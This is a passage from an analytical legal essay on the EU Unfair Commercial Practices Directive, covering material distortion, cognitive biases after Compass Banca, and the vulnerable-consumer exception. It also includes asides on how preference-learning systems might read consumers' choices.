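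Ben buys a bicycle for €3,000 after reading an accurate specification and taking a test ride. He lives on the fourth floor without a lift, cannot carry the bicycle upstairs, and rides it twice. He could have foreseen that it was a poor purchase, but the dealer did nothing to impair his judgement, so he has no complaint under the 2005 Directive.

Other law may protect buyers like Ben. van Boom and colleagues discuss a 2009 Dutch case in which a bank had sold inherently dangerous investment products to the public. The Dutch Supreme Court found no misleading omission under the EU rules, because a reasonably observant consumer should have made an effort to understand the contract and its risks. But it still held that the bank had breached Dutch tort law by failing to warn customers explicitly and to check that the investment was suitable and affordable for them. Checking suitability means considering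 whether the choice is good for the buyer, which the test for material distortion does not require.

Clara worries about running out of power and believes the claim that the bicycle has a range of 100 km. If she had known the truth, she would have bought a rival's model. She never rides further than 20 km and loves the bicycle. Her choice was still impaired, and a court could condemn the claim without asking how she feels about her purchase. A preference learner could correctly infer from her five-star rating that she likes the bicycle, but it would be wrong to infer from her purchase that she would have preferred it to the rival's model had she known the facts.

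David also believes the claim, but he wants the bicycle because his sister has the same one. He would have bought it whatever its range, so the claim did not distort his decision to buy. The dealer may still have broken the law, because the court considers the average consumer and not David. His purchase is good evidence of what he wants, and a preference learner would lose that evidence if it discarded every choice made under an unlawful practice.

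Transactional decisions include the terms of a purchase, so "He would have bought it anyway" is also a limited defence. If David would have used the shorter range to negotiate €200 off the price, the claim changed his decision.

### What the comparison leaves open

The Court compares the consumer's decision with the one he would have made without the practice, but a practice can be absent in several ways. The supermarket in Trento could have left the laptop out of its leaflet, and the shopper might have stayed at home. It could have printed a warning that the laptop might be out of stock, and he might have telephoned first. Or it could have kept enough laptops in stock, and he would have made the same trip, so on this comparison the leaflet did not change his decision to go. To find a distortion, a court has to hold the stock fixed and imagine a different leaflet. This is the sensible comparison,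 but the Court did not spell it out.

For omissions, Article 7 largely settles what the trader's offer should be compared with. The natural comparison is the same offer with the missing information included, and when a trader invites consumers to buy, the Article lists what they need to know, such as the product's main characteristics, the price including taxes and any right to withdraw. For harassment, the comparison is the same offer from a salesman who leaves when asked.

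The test is harder to apply to presentation, because every offer has to be presented in some way. A dealer who shows both the full price of €3,000 and the instalments of €125 a month for two years has to put one figure first. Suppose that 40 in 100 visitors buy when the monthly figure comes first and 30 when the full price does. Each order changes some decisions relative to the other, and Article 2(e) does not identify which order is neutral. A court could take honest practice in the trade as its baseline, but it would then be using a standard for traders' conduct to decide whether the buyer's choice was impaired.

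The Directive also does not specify how large the effect must be. "Appreciably" might refer to how badly a practice impairs one person's judgement, how likely it is to change the decision, or how many people it affects. The number of people cannot be decisive, because the Court has held, in a Hungarian case that van Boom cites, that wrong information given on a single occasion can be a commercial practice. The sum of money cannot be decisive either, if a wasted trip to a supermarket is enough. The remaining measure is how strongly the practice influences the average consumer, and courts have no scale for that.

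Recital 6 acknowledges that some practices may have a negligible effect, but it gives no threshold. According to IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), the Court said in *Compass Banca* that not every risk of a cognitive bias amounts to material distortion. For aggressive practices, Emiliou would have the national court consider any other circumstances that mitigate or aggravate the pressure.

### How the banned list avoids the comparison

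A court does not have to assess the trader's diligence or the effect on consumers' behaviour if a practice is on the Annex I list. In 2016 van Boom counted 23 misleading and 8 aggressive practices on the list. One is calling a product free when the consumer has to pay more than the unavoidable cost of responding to the offer and collecting the item or having it delivered. Another is giving people the false impression that they have won a prize, when there is no prize or they have to pay to claim it.

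The Court applied the prize rule strictly in *Purely Creative*, a 2012 case that van Boom summarises. The rule applied even if the cost was tiny compared with the value of the prize, or the trader also offered a free way to claim. Under Article 2(e), the trader could have argued that the cost changed nobody's decision, because anyone would gladly pay for a stamp to collect €500, but that argument is no defence for a practice on the list.

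A court may still have to work out how consumers understand an offer, for example to decide whether a letter gives the impression of a prize. But it does not have to work out what they would have done if they had never received the letter.

The drawback of a list is that someone has to foresee the practice. Only the EU legislature can add to the present list. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, under the Digital Fairness Act proposal the Commission could itself add manipulative designs to a new part of the list, and any breach of the new digital duties would automatically be unfair. The academics in Tech Policy Press would let the Commission update the whole list. The Digital Fairness Act proposal still keeps the comparison online, since it would also prohibit interfaces that are likely to "otherwise materially distort" consumers' behaviour.

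The list is probably the easiest part of the law for a preference learner to use, because a program can often check whether a shop charged for something it called free, without estimating what customers would otherwise have done. But the list supports a weaker inference about their choices, since a practice can be on it even if most people who paid for the stamp would gladly have paid anyway. A finding of material distortion, by contrast, implies that the practice would probably change the typical buyer's decision.

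## Cognitive biases and the average consumer after Compass Banca

A court must make assumptions about how customers think when it asks how they would have decided without a trader's practice. Critics have long objected that the 2005 Directive assumes too much, as Rossella Incardona and Cristina Poncibò did in 2007 in *The Average Consumer, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, and the Cognitive Revolution*. Hinrichs and De Hert cite their article for the worry that the benchmark may protect people too little against cognitive biases, which are tendencies of judgement that push choices in a predictable direction.

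Suppose a bank offers a loan with optional insurance. It can quote separate prices, €160 a month for the loan and €12 for the insurance. Or it can quote a combined price of €172 a month "with full protection" and add that customers may drop the protection. Both quotes are accurate and offer the same options, so a perfectly rational customer would take the insurance under both or under neither. Real customers may well take it more often when they see the combined price. Psychologists call it a framing effect when people choose differently only because the same options are presented differently.

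Emiliou explained that the more rationally the imagined customer processes information, the less its presentation can distort her behaviour. A judge who assumes a perfectly rational customer must therefore conclude that the combined price has no such effect. A preference learner that makes the same assumption would misread the extra sales, just as it would misread contracts signed in front of a courier.

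### Packaging and split prices

The Court had already loosened the benchmark before it was asked about cognitive biases. *Teekanne* (2015) concerned a German fruit tea whose box showed raspberries and vanilla flowers, although the tea contained no raspberry or vanilla, or flavourings made from them. Shoppers could have learned this from the list of ingredients, which was accurate. The Court held that even an accurate list may fail to correct a false impression created by the rest of the packaging, though the buyer it described in *Mars* might have been expected to read the list. It left the German court to decide whether the packaging had misled consumers in this way. Hinrichs and De Hert see the ruling as a move from a strict reading of the benchmark to a more realistic analysis of how consumers react.

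*Canal Digital* (2016) concerned a Danish television company whose customers paid a monthly charge and a further charge every six months. Its advertisements displayed the monthly charge much more prominently. If the charges were €15 a month and €60 every six months, the subscription would cost €25 a month, and anyone who read the whole advertisement could work that out. The Court nevertheless held that splitting a price and emphasising one part can be misleading if it is likely to give average consumers a false impression of a good price and so change their decision.

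In both cases the buyer has access to the relevant facts and still makes a mistake. The Court had been more explicit about irrationality in its 2012 judgment on prize letters, *Purely Creative*. It described traders as exploiting the psychological effect of announcing a prize to induce choices that are not always rational, such as travelling a long way at great expense to collect cheap crockery. But that practice was on the Annex I list, so the Court did not have to decide whether the average consumer would make such a choice.

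### Loans and insurance signed together

The Court of Justice (CJEU) addressed cognitive biases directly in *Compass Banca SpA contre Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato* (2024). Between January 2015 and July 2018, the Italian bank Compass Banca offered insurance policies to customers who were taking out personal loans, and customers signed both contracts at the same time. The bank did not make the insurance a condition of the loan, and the policies covered events with no necessary connection to it. But one of those events was a decline in the customer's health, which could stop her from repaying, so she might easily think the two contracts belonged together. The Italian competition authority (AGCM) believed that customers widely took them for a single, inseparable offer.

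The authority opened an investigation in September 2018 and negotiated remedies with the bank. The bank offered to let every customer cancel the insurance unconditionally, without affecting the loan. The authority also wanted customers to sign for the insurance seven days after signing for the loan. The bank rejected this as disproportionate and complained that not all its competitors had to do the same. In March 2019 it offered instead to contact customers seven days after they had signed, ask whether they wanted to keep the policy, and pay the premium for those seven days itself. The authority refused. In November 2019 it found that the bank had used an aggressive practice to force the two products together, ordered it to stop, and fined it €4.7 million. According to Hinrichs and De Hert, when the authority assessed how serious the breach was, it stressed that people who ask for loans are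 typically in need and want the money quickly.

The two sides fought hard over seven days, even though a customer can have the loan with or without the insurance whether she has a right to cancel or has to come back a week later to sign for the insurance. If she does nothing, she keeps the insurance under a right to cancel but never buys it under an interval. A perfectly rational customer would end up with the same contracts either way, at least if cancelling takes no more trouble than signing, so the dispute makes sense only if many customers are not perfectly rational.

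The bank lost in a regional court in 2021 and appealed to the Council of State, which referred five questions to the Court of Justice in October 2022. The first was whether the concept of the average consumer should refer not only to *homo economicus* but also to the findings on bounded rationality, the view that people decide with limited information, attention and processing capacity. The Council of State thought that these findings justified more protection where traders may influence how consumers think, as they increasingly do in modern markets. The wording of the question implied that EU law had used *homo economicus* until then, but Emiliou pointed out that neither the Court nor the 2005 Directive had ever used the term.

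### The Advocate General's argument

Emiliou used *homo economicus* to mean a buyer who confidently gathers and processes information before deciding, and who sees all the consequences of his choices. He thought the average consumer need not be such a person. He first pointed to the flexibility of recital 18, which he read as requiring courts to adapt the average consumer to the circumstances. They may consider how complex the field is, what people can be expected to know about the product, and how likely they are to fall for a bias. A consumer who acts rationally in one situation may be unable to do so when buying compulsively or under emotional stress.

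He then argued from the recital's wording that a "typical consumer" need not be perfectly rational, and that "reasonably" does not mean "perfectly" or even "particularly". In his view, the formula only stops courts from taking the perspective of people so careless that protecting them would be disproportionate. He cited Commission guidance that excludes only the "very credulous, naive or cursory consumer", which he called "quite a low minimum threshold".

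That reading is generous, and it is hard to reconcile with case law he also accepts, which treats the average consumer as neither less nor more circumspect than the formula describes. If the formula excludes only the hopelessly careless, the benchmark is closer to a minimum than to an average, and Anna, the kiosk customer who misjudged the Mars wrapper, would probably meet it.

Emiliou then argued from the Directive's purpose that the EU would not have adopted a law against distorting consumers' behaviour if it had thought that consumers always act rationally. He found support in the Directive's use of terms such as "deceive", "influence" and "apply pressure", which in his view imply that traders can manipulate consumers.

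The Council of State wanted to know whether the law protects people from mistakes they make with accurate information in front of them, and this argument does not establish that it does. Rational people also need protection from lies and threats. A perfectly rational buyer who reads that an electric bicycle has a range of 100 km, and cannot check the figure, will believe it if dealers are usually honest, and a perfectly rational person will hand over a wallet at gunpoint. A law against lies and threats is therefore no evidence that lawmakers thought people irrational. The argument does work against the extreme version of *homo economicus*, who already knows everything relevant.

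Emiliou also addressed *Deroo-Blanquart*, a case about computers sold with pre-installed software. The Court had said there that a trader may satisfy the requirement of fairness particularly by giving consumers correct information, which could suggest that informed consumers need no further help. He read the remark narrowly. In his view, correct information was one indication that the trader had behaved honestly, and the Court had not assumed that consumers would use it rationally. He also rejected the bank's argument that the exception for vulnerable groups implies a rational average consumer.

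He concluded that the average consumer may be rational in some situations and boundedly rational in others. A national judge would then have two models of the consumer and only a loose list of circumstances for choosing between them. The legal scholar Martijn Hesselink warns that if courts allow for bounded rationality only where a trader obviously exploits a bias, *homo economicus* may start to look like a sound standard in all other cases.

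### The Court's more cautious answer

In its ruling of 14 November 2024, the Court reformulated the question as whether courts must define the average consumer by the familiar formula alone or must also take account of constraints such as cognitive biases.

Its reasoning began with limits. The benchmark is objective, so it does not depend on what a particular customer knew, and a practice that would mislead only a very credulous or naive consumer escapes the prohibition. But working out the average consumer's reaction is not a purely theoretical exercise, and courts must also take more realistic considerations into account, as far as recital 18 allows. (In the French version the Court calls the concept "not static" at this point, where the recital has "not statistical". This may be a slip, though it suits the argument.)

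The Court then explained that "reasonably well-informed" refers only to what any consumer may reasonably be presumed to know. It does not cover information specific to the transaction, because Article 7 makes the trader responsible for supplying that. A customer of Compass Banca should therefore know that banks charge interest, but not necessarily whether this bank lends to people who refuse its insurance. A blog commentary on the judgment, *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), infers that consumers do not have to seek out material information that the trader is legally required to give them. This answers part of the rational-buyer objection, since *homo economicus* is supposed to gather information as well as process it.

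The words "reasonably observant and circumspect" were harder to reconcile with bias. The CJEU held that they do not prevent a court from considering biases, provided that they are likely to affect even a person who fits this description, and strongly enough to distort her behaviour materially. It relied on its earlier judgments. In *Lloyd* it had accepted that consumers' attention varies with the product, and in *Canal Digital* that an advertisement can give a mistaken impression. In the case about SIM cards it had thought the average consumer unlikely to have the technical knowledge to choose fully rationally. According to *Who is the average consumer?*, lawyers had usually discussed such cases as deviations from the benchmark. The Court now used them as evidence of what the benchmark had always meant.

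The Court then required more than a risk of bias. It must be "duly established" that, in the specific circumstances, the practice can affect the consent of a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person so much that it materially distorts her behaviour. This qualification has attracted the most comment.

In Emiliou's view, the average consumer could be a different kind of person in a different situation, whereas the Court treats her as always careful but still capable of being misled. Suppose one of the bank's customers signed the insurance contract without looking at it, while another read both the loan and insurance contracts and concluded, because the bank had presented them together, that it would not lend without the insurance. The Court's test can take account of the second customer's mistake, because she made it despite taking reasonable care. It probably cannot excuse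 the first customer, since a circumspect person looks at what she signs.

### Framing without pressure

The Council of State had also asked whether the way the bank presented its offers was aggressive in itself. The CJEU called this practice "framing", but *Who is the average consumer?* points out that the word normally refers to the bias, not the sales technique. The practice is not on the Annex I list, so a court cannot treat it as unfair in all circumstances. It is also not aggressive merely because it is likely to produce a framing bias. Offering someone two contracts at once is not harassment or coercion in the ordinary sense of those words. Undue influence requires pressure, and the Court found none in simultaneous offers as such, even if customers have no time to reflect between the signatures.

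The Court then directed the Italian judges to the rules on misleading practices. A practice is misleading if it deceives consumers about whether they need a service and so changes their decision. A trader that presents two separate offers together may therefore have to give customers extra information so that they do not think the offers are linked. AGCM said that Compass Banca had not told its customers that the insurance was optional. The bank maintained that it had told them and had given them the documents in advance. The Court left the Council of State to decide whether the practice was misleading, aggressive or neither.

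Emiliou had been more open to finding aggression. He agreed with the Council of State that the customers' need for money, the complexity of the contracts, the simultaneous offers and the short time to accept them were relevant to undue influence. He added that mentioning the customer's possible illness might count as exploiting a misfortune. The Court repeated the Council of State's list only when summarising the Council's questions. *Who is the average consumer?* treats the list as factors that courts should consider, and welcomes it because it goes beyond biases. That may be sensible, but the judgment does not clearly endorse the list.

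The distinction between pressure and deception works well for a customer who wrongly believes that she has to buy the insurance, but less well when framing changes her choice without giving her a false belief. She may know that the insurance is optional and still take it because €12 looks tiny beside €160. In that case, the framing alone has changed her choice, without deception or pressure. The general clause might still apply if the bank fell short of professional diligence and the presentation appreciably impaired her ability to make an informed decision, but the Court did not discuss that possibility.

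### The seven-day interval

The Court was also more cautious than Emiliou about the remedy. He thought an authority that had found the practice unfair could obviously require seven days between the signatures. The Court agreed, but set conditions. An authority may not impose an interval as a general or preventive rule unless national legislation expressly provides for this. Member states may adopt stricter rules for financial services, but those rules must be specific, precise and clear. Once an authority has examined a particular trader's practice and found it unfair, it may order a reasonable interval, unless another measure would be equally effective and restrict the trader's freedom to do business less. The EU rules on selling insurance do not prevent this, because the provision the Council of State asked about only requires sellers to let customers buy the main product separately.

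In setting these conditions, the Court relied on the freedom to provide services and the trader's freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. *Who is the average consumer?* questions why the Court did not weigh consumer protection against these freedoms, since the Charter mentions it too.

When a court decides whether a less restrictive remedy would be "equally effective", it must again consider how rational customers are, as it did when assessing the practice itself. A right to cancel restricts the bank less than a required interval between signing the loan and insurance contracts, and for perfectly rational customers it would be about as effective. But if customers tend to leave things as they are, many of them will keep insurance that they would never have come back to buy. The court therefore has to judge how strong that tendency is. The Court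 of Justice gave no guidance on this, although it would be strange to assume a more rational customer for the remedy than for the breach.

### Continuity, caution or a high bar

Lawyers disagree about how much the judgment changed. GALA's *Balancing rationality and reality*, a comment from a network of advertising lawyers, concludes that the judgment "does not revolutionize" European consumer protection law. Bartolini (2025) calls the Court's answer commendably lukewarm. There is a good case for continuity, since the Court kept the average-consumer formula and had never endorsed *homo economicus*. In *Canal Digital* it had already accepted, under the 2005 Directive itself, that presentation can mislead a person who has access to all the facts.

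Hinrichs and De Hert see the judgment as a "very cautious adaptation". They point out that *Lloyd* and *Teekanne* concerned trade marks and food, and that the Court had not previously said in general that biases can impair consumers' behaviour. Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, also finds that the judgment allows a change in how courts construct the average consumer, though he approves of it only in part. *Canal Digital* weakens the point that the earlier cases came from special fields, since it was an ordinary advertising case. But the general statement is new, and it is useful because a lawyer who wants a court to consider a bias can now cite *Compass Banca* without needing a precedent from a particular field.

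Hinrichs and De Hert slightly overstate the judgment when they write that it requires national courts to take biases into account. The Court held only that the definition of the average consumer does not exclude biases. In practice the difference may be small, because a judge with good evidence that a bias changes most customers' decisions could hardly ignore it and still claim to have determined their typical reaction.

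The harder disagreement is over the words "duly established". Hinrichs and De Hert think they set a rather high threshold, and *Who is the average consumer?* also describes a high bar. But the words may only express the ordinary requirement of proof. An authority always has to establish that a practice is unfair, and under *Trento Sviluppo* even a false statement is misleading only if it is likely to change a decision. Hinrichs and De Hert draw this parallel themselves. The Court also did not require proof that a bias had changed anyone's decision, because the practice need only be capable of distorting behaviour.

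However, courts do not ask for the same proof when they assume that consumers are careful. The judges in *Mars* cited no evidence for what reasonably circumspect consumers know, and *Gut Springenheide* allows national courts to presume what consumers expect. If a court may presume care but needs evidence of bias, it will treat consumers as careful when there is little evidence either way, and real consumers may go unprotected. The high-threshold reading is therefore probably right about the judgment's effect, even if the wording demands nothing unusual. A preference learner that presumed care in the same way would take choices at face value until somebody proved that a particular setting distorts them.

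### Whether to rewrite the definition

The EU legislature could change that starting point by adopting a definition of the average consumer. The current description appears only in a recital. ACM, the Dutch consumer and competition authority, and BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, favour a new definition. CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, and DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, oppose a fundamental revision.

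Rewriting the legal definition of the average consumer would still be useful after *Compass Banca*. The judgment allows cognitive biases to be considered, but this helps consumers only when the authority has the evidence and the judge is willing to look at it. If the law itself described the average consumer as a person with limited attention, authorities would not have to prove this in every case, and traders would have to do more to justify relying on small print. Some scholars, according to Hinrichs and De Hert, would go further and have the law treat vulnerability as a condition everyone shares, particularly in digital markets, where firms can design interfaces to detect, amplify or even create people's weaknesses.

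On the other side, the judgment confirms that courts can already consider biases under the present wording. A new definition might also settle less than its supporters hope. *Who is the average consumer?* argues that judges who work out the typical reaction are also deciding how much protection consumers should have, which no account of human psychology can decide for them. The legislature would also have to choose which account to adopt. Critics of behavioural research complain that it neglects how social practices, culture and institutions shape people's choices, and a definition built around the biases that psychologists emphasise today could date quickly. These seem better reasons for drafting a definition loosely than for having none.

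The Digital Fairness Act proposal keeps the general clause, so courts would still have to decide how the average consumer thinks when judging practices that the new rules do not name, such as a bank clerk presenting two contracts together for signature.

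## The vulnerable-consumer exception

Some people are much easier to exploit than the average consumer, even when a court imagines that consumer realistically. A seven-year-old may not realise that an advertiser wants to sell her something, and a man in constant pain may believe in a cure that his healthy neighbour would dismiss. The 2005 Directive protects such people by letting the court judge a practice from their perspective instead of the average consumer's.

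### Three benchmarks

Under Article 5, a court normally takes the perspective of the average consumer whom the practice reaches. If the trader directs the practice at a particular group, the court uses that group's average member instead. It does the same for a vulnerable group if the trader addresses everyone but the practice is likely to distort only that group's decisions.

Duivenvoorde (2013) explains in *The Protection of Vulnerable Consumers under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* that the target-group rule depends on whom the trader addresses, while the vulnerable-group rule depends on whom the practice affects. An advertisement for toys shown between children's television programmes addresses children, so the court considers how the average child in the audience would understand it. But a target group need not be vulnerable. Readers of a magazine for amateur electricians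 probably understand technical claims better than most people, so a court might expect more of them than of the average consumer.

According to Duivenvoorde, the Directive does not settle how a court should treat a mixed audience, or an advertisement that reaches the general public but appeals mainly to one group.

The vulnerable-group rule in Article 5(3) was not in the original proposal for the Directive. It was added because the EU's Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, objected that the average-consumer benchmark would deprive the law of its protective character, and the European Parliament shared the concern.

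### Article 5(3), condition by condition

Suppose an alarm company posts a leaflet to all 4,000 homes in a district, offering to install an alarm for €1,800. The leaflet says that local burglaries have tripled in a year, which is true, because they rose from two to six. Most residents wonder what the number was before, or throw the leaflet away. Elsa, who is 84 and lives alone, is frightened and orders an alarm, as do most people of her age in the district who live alone. She would not have ordered it if she had known the actual numbers.

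A reasonably circumspect person would probably not buy an alarm because of this leaflet, so it may well pass the ordinary test. Elsa's perspective counts only if the case meets the conditions in Article 5(3).

The European Parliament and Council require that the leaflet be likely to materially distort the behaviour "only" of a vulnerable group. If "only" is a strict requirement, the special rule does not apply when the leaflet also frightens a few nervous 50-year-olds. Duivenvoorde points out that the rule might then protect neither group from a practice that harmed both older people and people with a mental illness. He thinks it more likely that "only" just indicates when a court needs the special rule. This reading makes more sense, because a leaflet that also distorted the average consumer's decision would already be unfair under the ordinary test.

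The group must also be clearly identifiable. Ondrejová (2025), in *Definition of a Particularly Vulnerable Consumer Under Directive 2005/29/EC*, doubts that such groups ever have clear limits, since nobody can say exactly when childhood ends or old age begins. The choice of limits can decide the case. Suppose the leaflet would frighten 60% of residents over 80 who live alone into ordering an alarm, but only 15% of all residents over 65. The average member would probably buy an alarm if the court used the narrower group, but not if it used the wider one. Article 5(3) does not specify which group to use.

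Elsa's group must be particularly vulnerable to the practice or to the product. Elsa may be vulnerable to a sales practice that plays on fear of burglars, for example, and still choose carpets shrewdly. A person with a gambling addiction may be vulnerable to the product itself, such as a betting offer, however plainly the trader describes it.

The vulnerability must result from mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. Elsa's age seems to satisfy this condition but may not be what makes her vulnerable. Ondrejová, who also mentions sellers of burglar alarms, explains that older people are often lonely and therefore more willing to believe alarming crime statistics. On that account, the cause of the vulnerability is loneliness, which is merely more common in old age.

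The company must also have been reasonably able to foresee the effect, though it need not have intended to exploit anyone. Ondrejová, drawing on the Commission's guidance, explains that traders have to take only reasonable measures, since a few extremely naive people will misunderstand even the most honest offer. The alarm company could probably have foreseen that a leaflet about burglars would frighten older people who live alone, and it could hardly deny this if its order book showed that most of its customers were over 80.

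Article 5(3) allows ordinary advertising exaggeration. The company could rely on this proviso if its leaflet promised that customers would "sleep like a baby", but not for the burglary figure, which readers are meant to take literally. The proviso is harder to apply to exaggerations that most adults recognise but the vulnerable group does not. Ondrejová cites a 2010 ruling of the Czech Supreme Administrative Court that how far an advertiser may exaggerate depends on the audience's age and ability to notice it. This is sensible, although it leaves the proviso with little independent effect. Ondrejová also insists that vulnerable consumers are not fools and would not conclude from a slogan about eating apples that they will never need a doctor.

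If the leaflet meets these conditions, the court judges it as a typical resident of Elsa's age and situation would understand it, and will probably find it misleading. If it does, the company has to stop using the leaflet altogether, even though it misled only a minority of the 4,000 households. Applying the same rule to every household makes sense for a prohibition, because the company cannot easily send Elsa and her neighbour different leaflets. But there is no reason for a preference learner to treat all the resulting sales alike. Elsa's order is weak evidence that she wanted an alarm, while an order from a neighbour who looked up the numbers first is good evidence.

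Duivenvoorde warns that Article 5(3) could cover practically everything or practically nothing, depending on how it is read. Almost any advertisement to the general public will mislead somebody, so a broad reading would force traders to make every advertisement "idiot proof". A strict reading of each condition would leave hardly any cases. He finds it difficult to think of a clear case that the vulnerable-group rule would cover but the target-group rule would not.

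The alarm leaflet may be such a case, since it went to every home. If the company had posted it only to a block of sheltered flats for older people, the target-group rule would have applied, and the authority would not have had to prove what made the residents vulnerable or what the company could foresee. The authority's task is therefore harder when a trader sends the same leaflet to more people, which is a little odd.

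### *Buet* and the cases since

The idea that some buyers need special protection is older than the average-consumer formula. In *Buet* (1989), the Court of Justice accepted a French ban on selling educational material door to door, even though the ban restricted trade. According to Ondrejová, the Court reasoned that people who buy such material are often behind in their education and trying to catch up. This makes them particularly vulnerable to a seller who promises that it will improve their job prospects, and so more likely to make an ill-considered purchase.

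In *Clinique* and *Mars*, decided a few years later, the Court rejected restrictions because it thought buyers could look after themselves. The outcomes may differ from the earlier case because of the buyers, the doorstep selling, or the price of a long course compared with an ice cream. The reasoning Ondrejová reports is mainly about the buyers.

*Buet* fits the later wording of Article 5(3) rather badly. People who left school early are not infirm, and they may be of any age. The Court did not describe them as generally credulous either, since their vulnerability came from their hope of a better job and the salesman's use of that hope. Ondrejová lists the case under consumers who do not know foreign languages, but her reasons concern missed education.

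Few later decisions show how the exception works, and some of the clearest are Czech. The Supreme Administrative Court held in January 2014 that judges assessing an advertisement aimed at sick people must take into account that such people have weaker critical judgement and place more trust in advertisements that promise a cure. Six months later it added that the average person with an illness is undoubtedly more likely than a healthy person to believe a claim about curing it. In 2015 it held that people arranging a relative's funeral usually lack information and are much less able to make decisions.

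In January 2014 the court referred to the advertisement's target group, which suggests that it could have reached the same result without Article 5(3) and supports Duivenvoorde's doubts about what the provision adds. The funeral ruling shows that vulnerability can come and go quickly, since a careful buyer may lose her judgement for a week and then recover it.

In another 2014 case, a Prague court considered a sales demonstration whose organiser had promised visitors three large salamis and a large neck of pork, then failed to deliver them. The court held that this promise alone could lead a consumer to make a decision he would not otherwise have made. It also thought that people at such demonstrations are largely capable of believing completely unrealistic sales talk. Ondrejová discusses the case in relation to older consumers, whom these events often target, but the promise of free meat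 might well attract the average consumer too.

Some courts do not choose the benchmark carefully. Duivenvoorde describes English and Dutch cases in which judges presumed that a practice affected the average consumer once they felt the trader was exploiting people's weaknesses, even though most consumers did not respond to the practice. He found the Italian authority similarly flexible about health advertising. This flexibility protects vulnerable people but makes the judgments less reliable as descriptions of consumers. A preference learner that treated such a judgment as evidence about the typical buyer would wrongly conclude, for example, that most people respond to prize letters.

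### Who counts as credulous

Credulity is the most difficult of the listed causes, because the Directive seems both to protect credulous people and to refuse them protection. The Court held in *Compass Banca* that a practice is not prohibited if it would mislead only a very credulous or naive person. Yet Article 5(3) lists credulity as a ground for special protection.

The two positions are compatible if the law ignores scattered credulous individuals but protects a credulous group that the trader could have recognised. The court must then identify the group by something other than its members' belief in the claim. If it could define the group as "people who believe leaflets like this one", every false claim would have a vulnerable group, and the average-consumer benchmark would no longer limit whom the law protects. The problem arises because, as Duivenvoorde points out, age and infirmity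 can explain why someone is easily misled, whereas credulity just means being easily misled, so the term could cover any vulnerable group.

The same circularity can arise in a preference learner. If it classified customers as unreliable choosers whenever they bought something it rated a bad purchase, it could dismiss as a mistake any choice that conflicted with its estimate of what people want. It needs a sign of unreliability that it can observe separately from the choice.

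One solution, proposed by Ondrejová, is to treat credulity as trust in a particular person or situation. A bright, experienced, university-educated pet owner may still believe whatever the vet recommends when her dog is seriously ill. A student who is not generally credulous may believe a lecturer who falsely says that nobody can pass the exam without a certain teaching aid. Ondrejová would not protect an educated, healthy person who simply trusts everyone. On this view, the court can identify the vulnerable group by its situation before asking what its members believed.

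Trusting a vet is usually sensible, because a pet owner can't check the diagnosis herself. A reasonably circumspect consumer would probably trust the vet too. If so, the pet owner does not need the exception, since a court could protect her by considering how the average consumer would act in the same situation.

The exception matters more in an example that Ondrejová takes from the Commission's guidance. A dishonest trader offers a "winning" lottery ticket on a website that anyone can visit, knowing that it will attract only credulous people, such as those in debt. The average consumer knows that nobody sells winning tickets, so the ordinary test would not protect these buyers. Debt helps to identify the group, although the Directive does not name debt as a cause of vulnerability. But many people in debt would not believe the offer either, so the average debtor may be no more credulous than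 anyone else.

### Whether the exception implies a rational average

The bank in *Compass Banca* argued that because the Directive has a special provision for particularly vulnerable groups, the average consumer must be someone who can act rationally in any circumstances. If this were right, a customer who misunderstood a combined offer of a loan and insurance would be protected only if she showed that she belonged to a vulnerable group.

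Emiliou disagreed, arguing that the legislature's wish to give vulnerable groups more protection does not mean that it wanted to give other people little protection or considered them invulnerable. The wording of Article 5(3) supports him because it refers to consumers who are "particularly" vulnerable, which Ondrejová reads as acknowledging that any consumer may be vulnerable to some extent.

Still, the bank's argument has some merit. If a court attributed every common weakness to the average consumer, including grief, illness and the inexperience of childhood, the exception would be redundant. The average consumer must therefore be more capable than the average member of a vulnerable group, at least in dealing with the practice in question. But this does not mean that the average consumer is fully rational, or even close to it. Elsa's neighbours may be much less likely than she is to order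 an unnecessary alarm and still make many mistakes about mobile-phone contracts.

For the same reason, a preference learner that treats some customers as less reliable has to estimate separately how reliable the others are, rather than assume they choose perfectly.

### Vulnerability as a situation

Duivenvoorde's main objection is that the Directive defines vulnerability by group, although it depends mostly on the person and the situation. He distinguishes between people who are less able to deal with a practice, people who encounter it more often and people who suffer more from its consequences. Pensioners may buy more from doorstep sellers simply because they are at home during the day. A poor borrower may understand a loan as well as a rich borrower and still be hurt more by it. The consumer benchmarks concern only the first kind of vulnerability, because they are about how someone understands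 and reacts to a practice.

In his view, the Commission confused these things in its earlier guidance. It cited false claims about wheelchair access and about whether phones work with hearing aids as examples of practices that affect people with disabilities. Such claims matter to those customers, but it is not clear that the customers are any worse at judging them. Being in a wheelchair, he writes, "does not necessarily affect your intelligence". A false claim about access would mislead even the average consumer who needs a wheelchair, so a court could protect her without assuming that she is less careful than others.

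Duivenvoorde similarly objects to classifying people by age. Many children do not grasp that an advertisement is trying to persuade them until they are seven or eight, but a 16-year-old reasons much as an adult does, though with less experience and weaker impulse control. Some older people process new information more slowly, but they may compensate by taking notes or relying on long experience, and surveys do not show that older people fall victim to unfair practices more often than others. He therefore recommends looking at specific reasons for vulnerability, such as cognitive decline or social isolation.

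Suppose Frank, who is 45, has just moved to Elsa's district for work. He knows nobody there, so he has no one to ask about the leaflet, and he orders an alarm for the same reason she does. Duivenvoorde asks why it should matter whether a person's isolation results from old age or from something else. If isolation explains both orders, a rule that protects Elsa but not Frank is hard to justify. Duivenvoorde suggests that courts should focus more on whether the trader exploited people's vulnerabilities and less on assigning those people to groups.

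Online marketing makes the objection more serious, because a trader can respond to a customer's situation as it changes. *The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication* (Strycharz and Duivenvoorde, 2021) gives several examples. Facebook allegedly offered advertisers a way to reach young users when they felt insecure and stressed. One marketing firm identified Monday morning as a time when women tend to feel unattractive, and advised sellers of beauty products to advertise to them then. Critics accused Uber of using data that showed when a customer's phone battery was low and the ride was therefore urgent.

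The women in the beauty example would not ordinarily be described as a vulnerable group, and by Wednesday they may be no easier to persuade than anyone else. Yet the advertiser can identify the right moment well enough to make money from it. Because the advertiser targets people in a certain state, a court could perhaps treat "women who feel unattractive this morning" as a target group and avoid Article 5(3). Strycharz and Duivenvoorde note that the Directive covers messages to a single consumer, but they still conclude that EU consumer law contains significant barriers to dealing with such exploitation.

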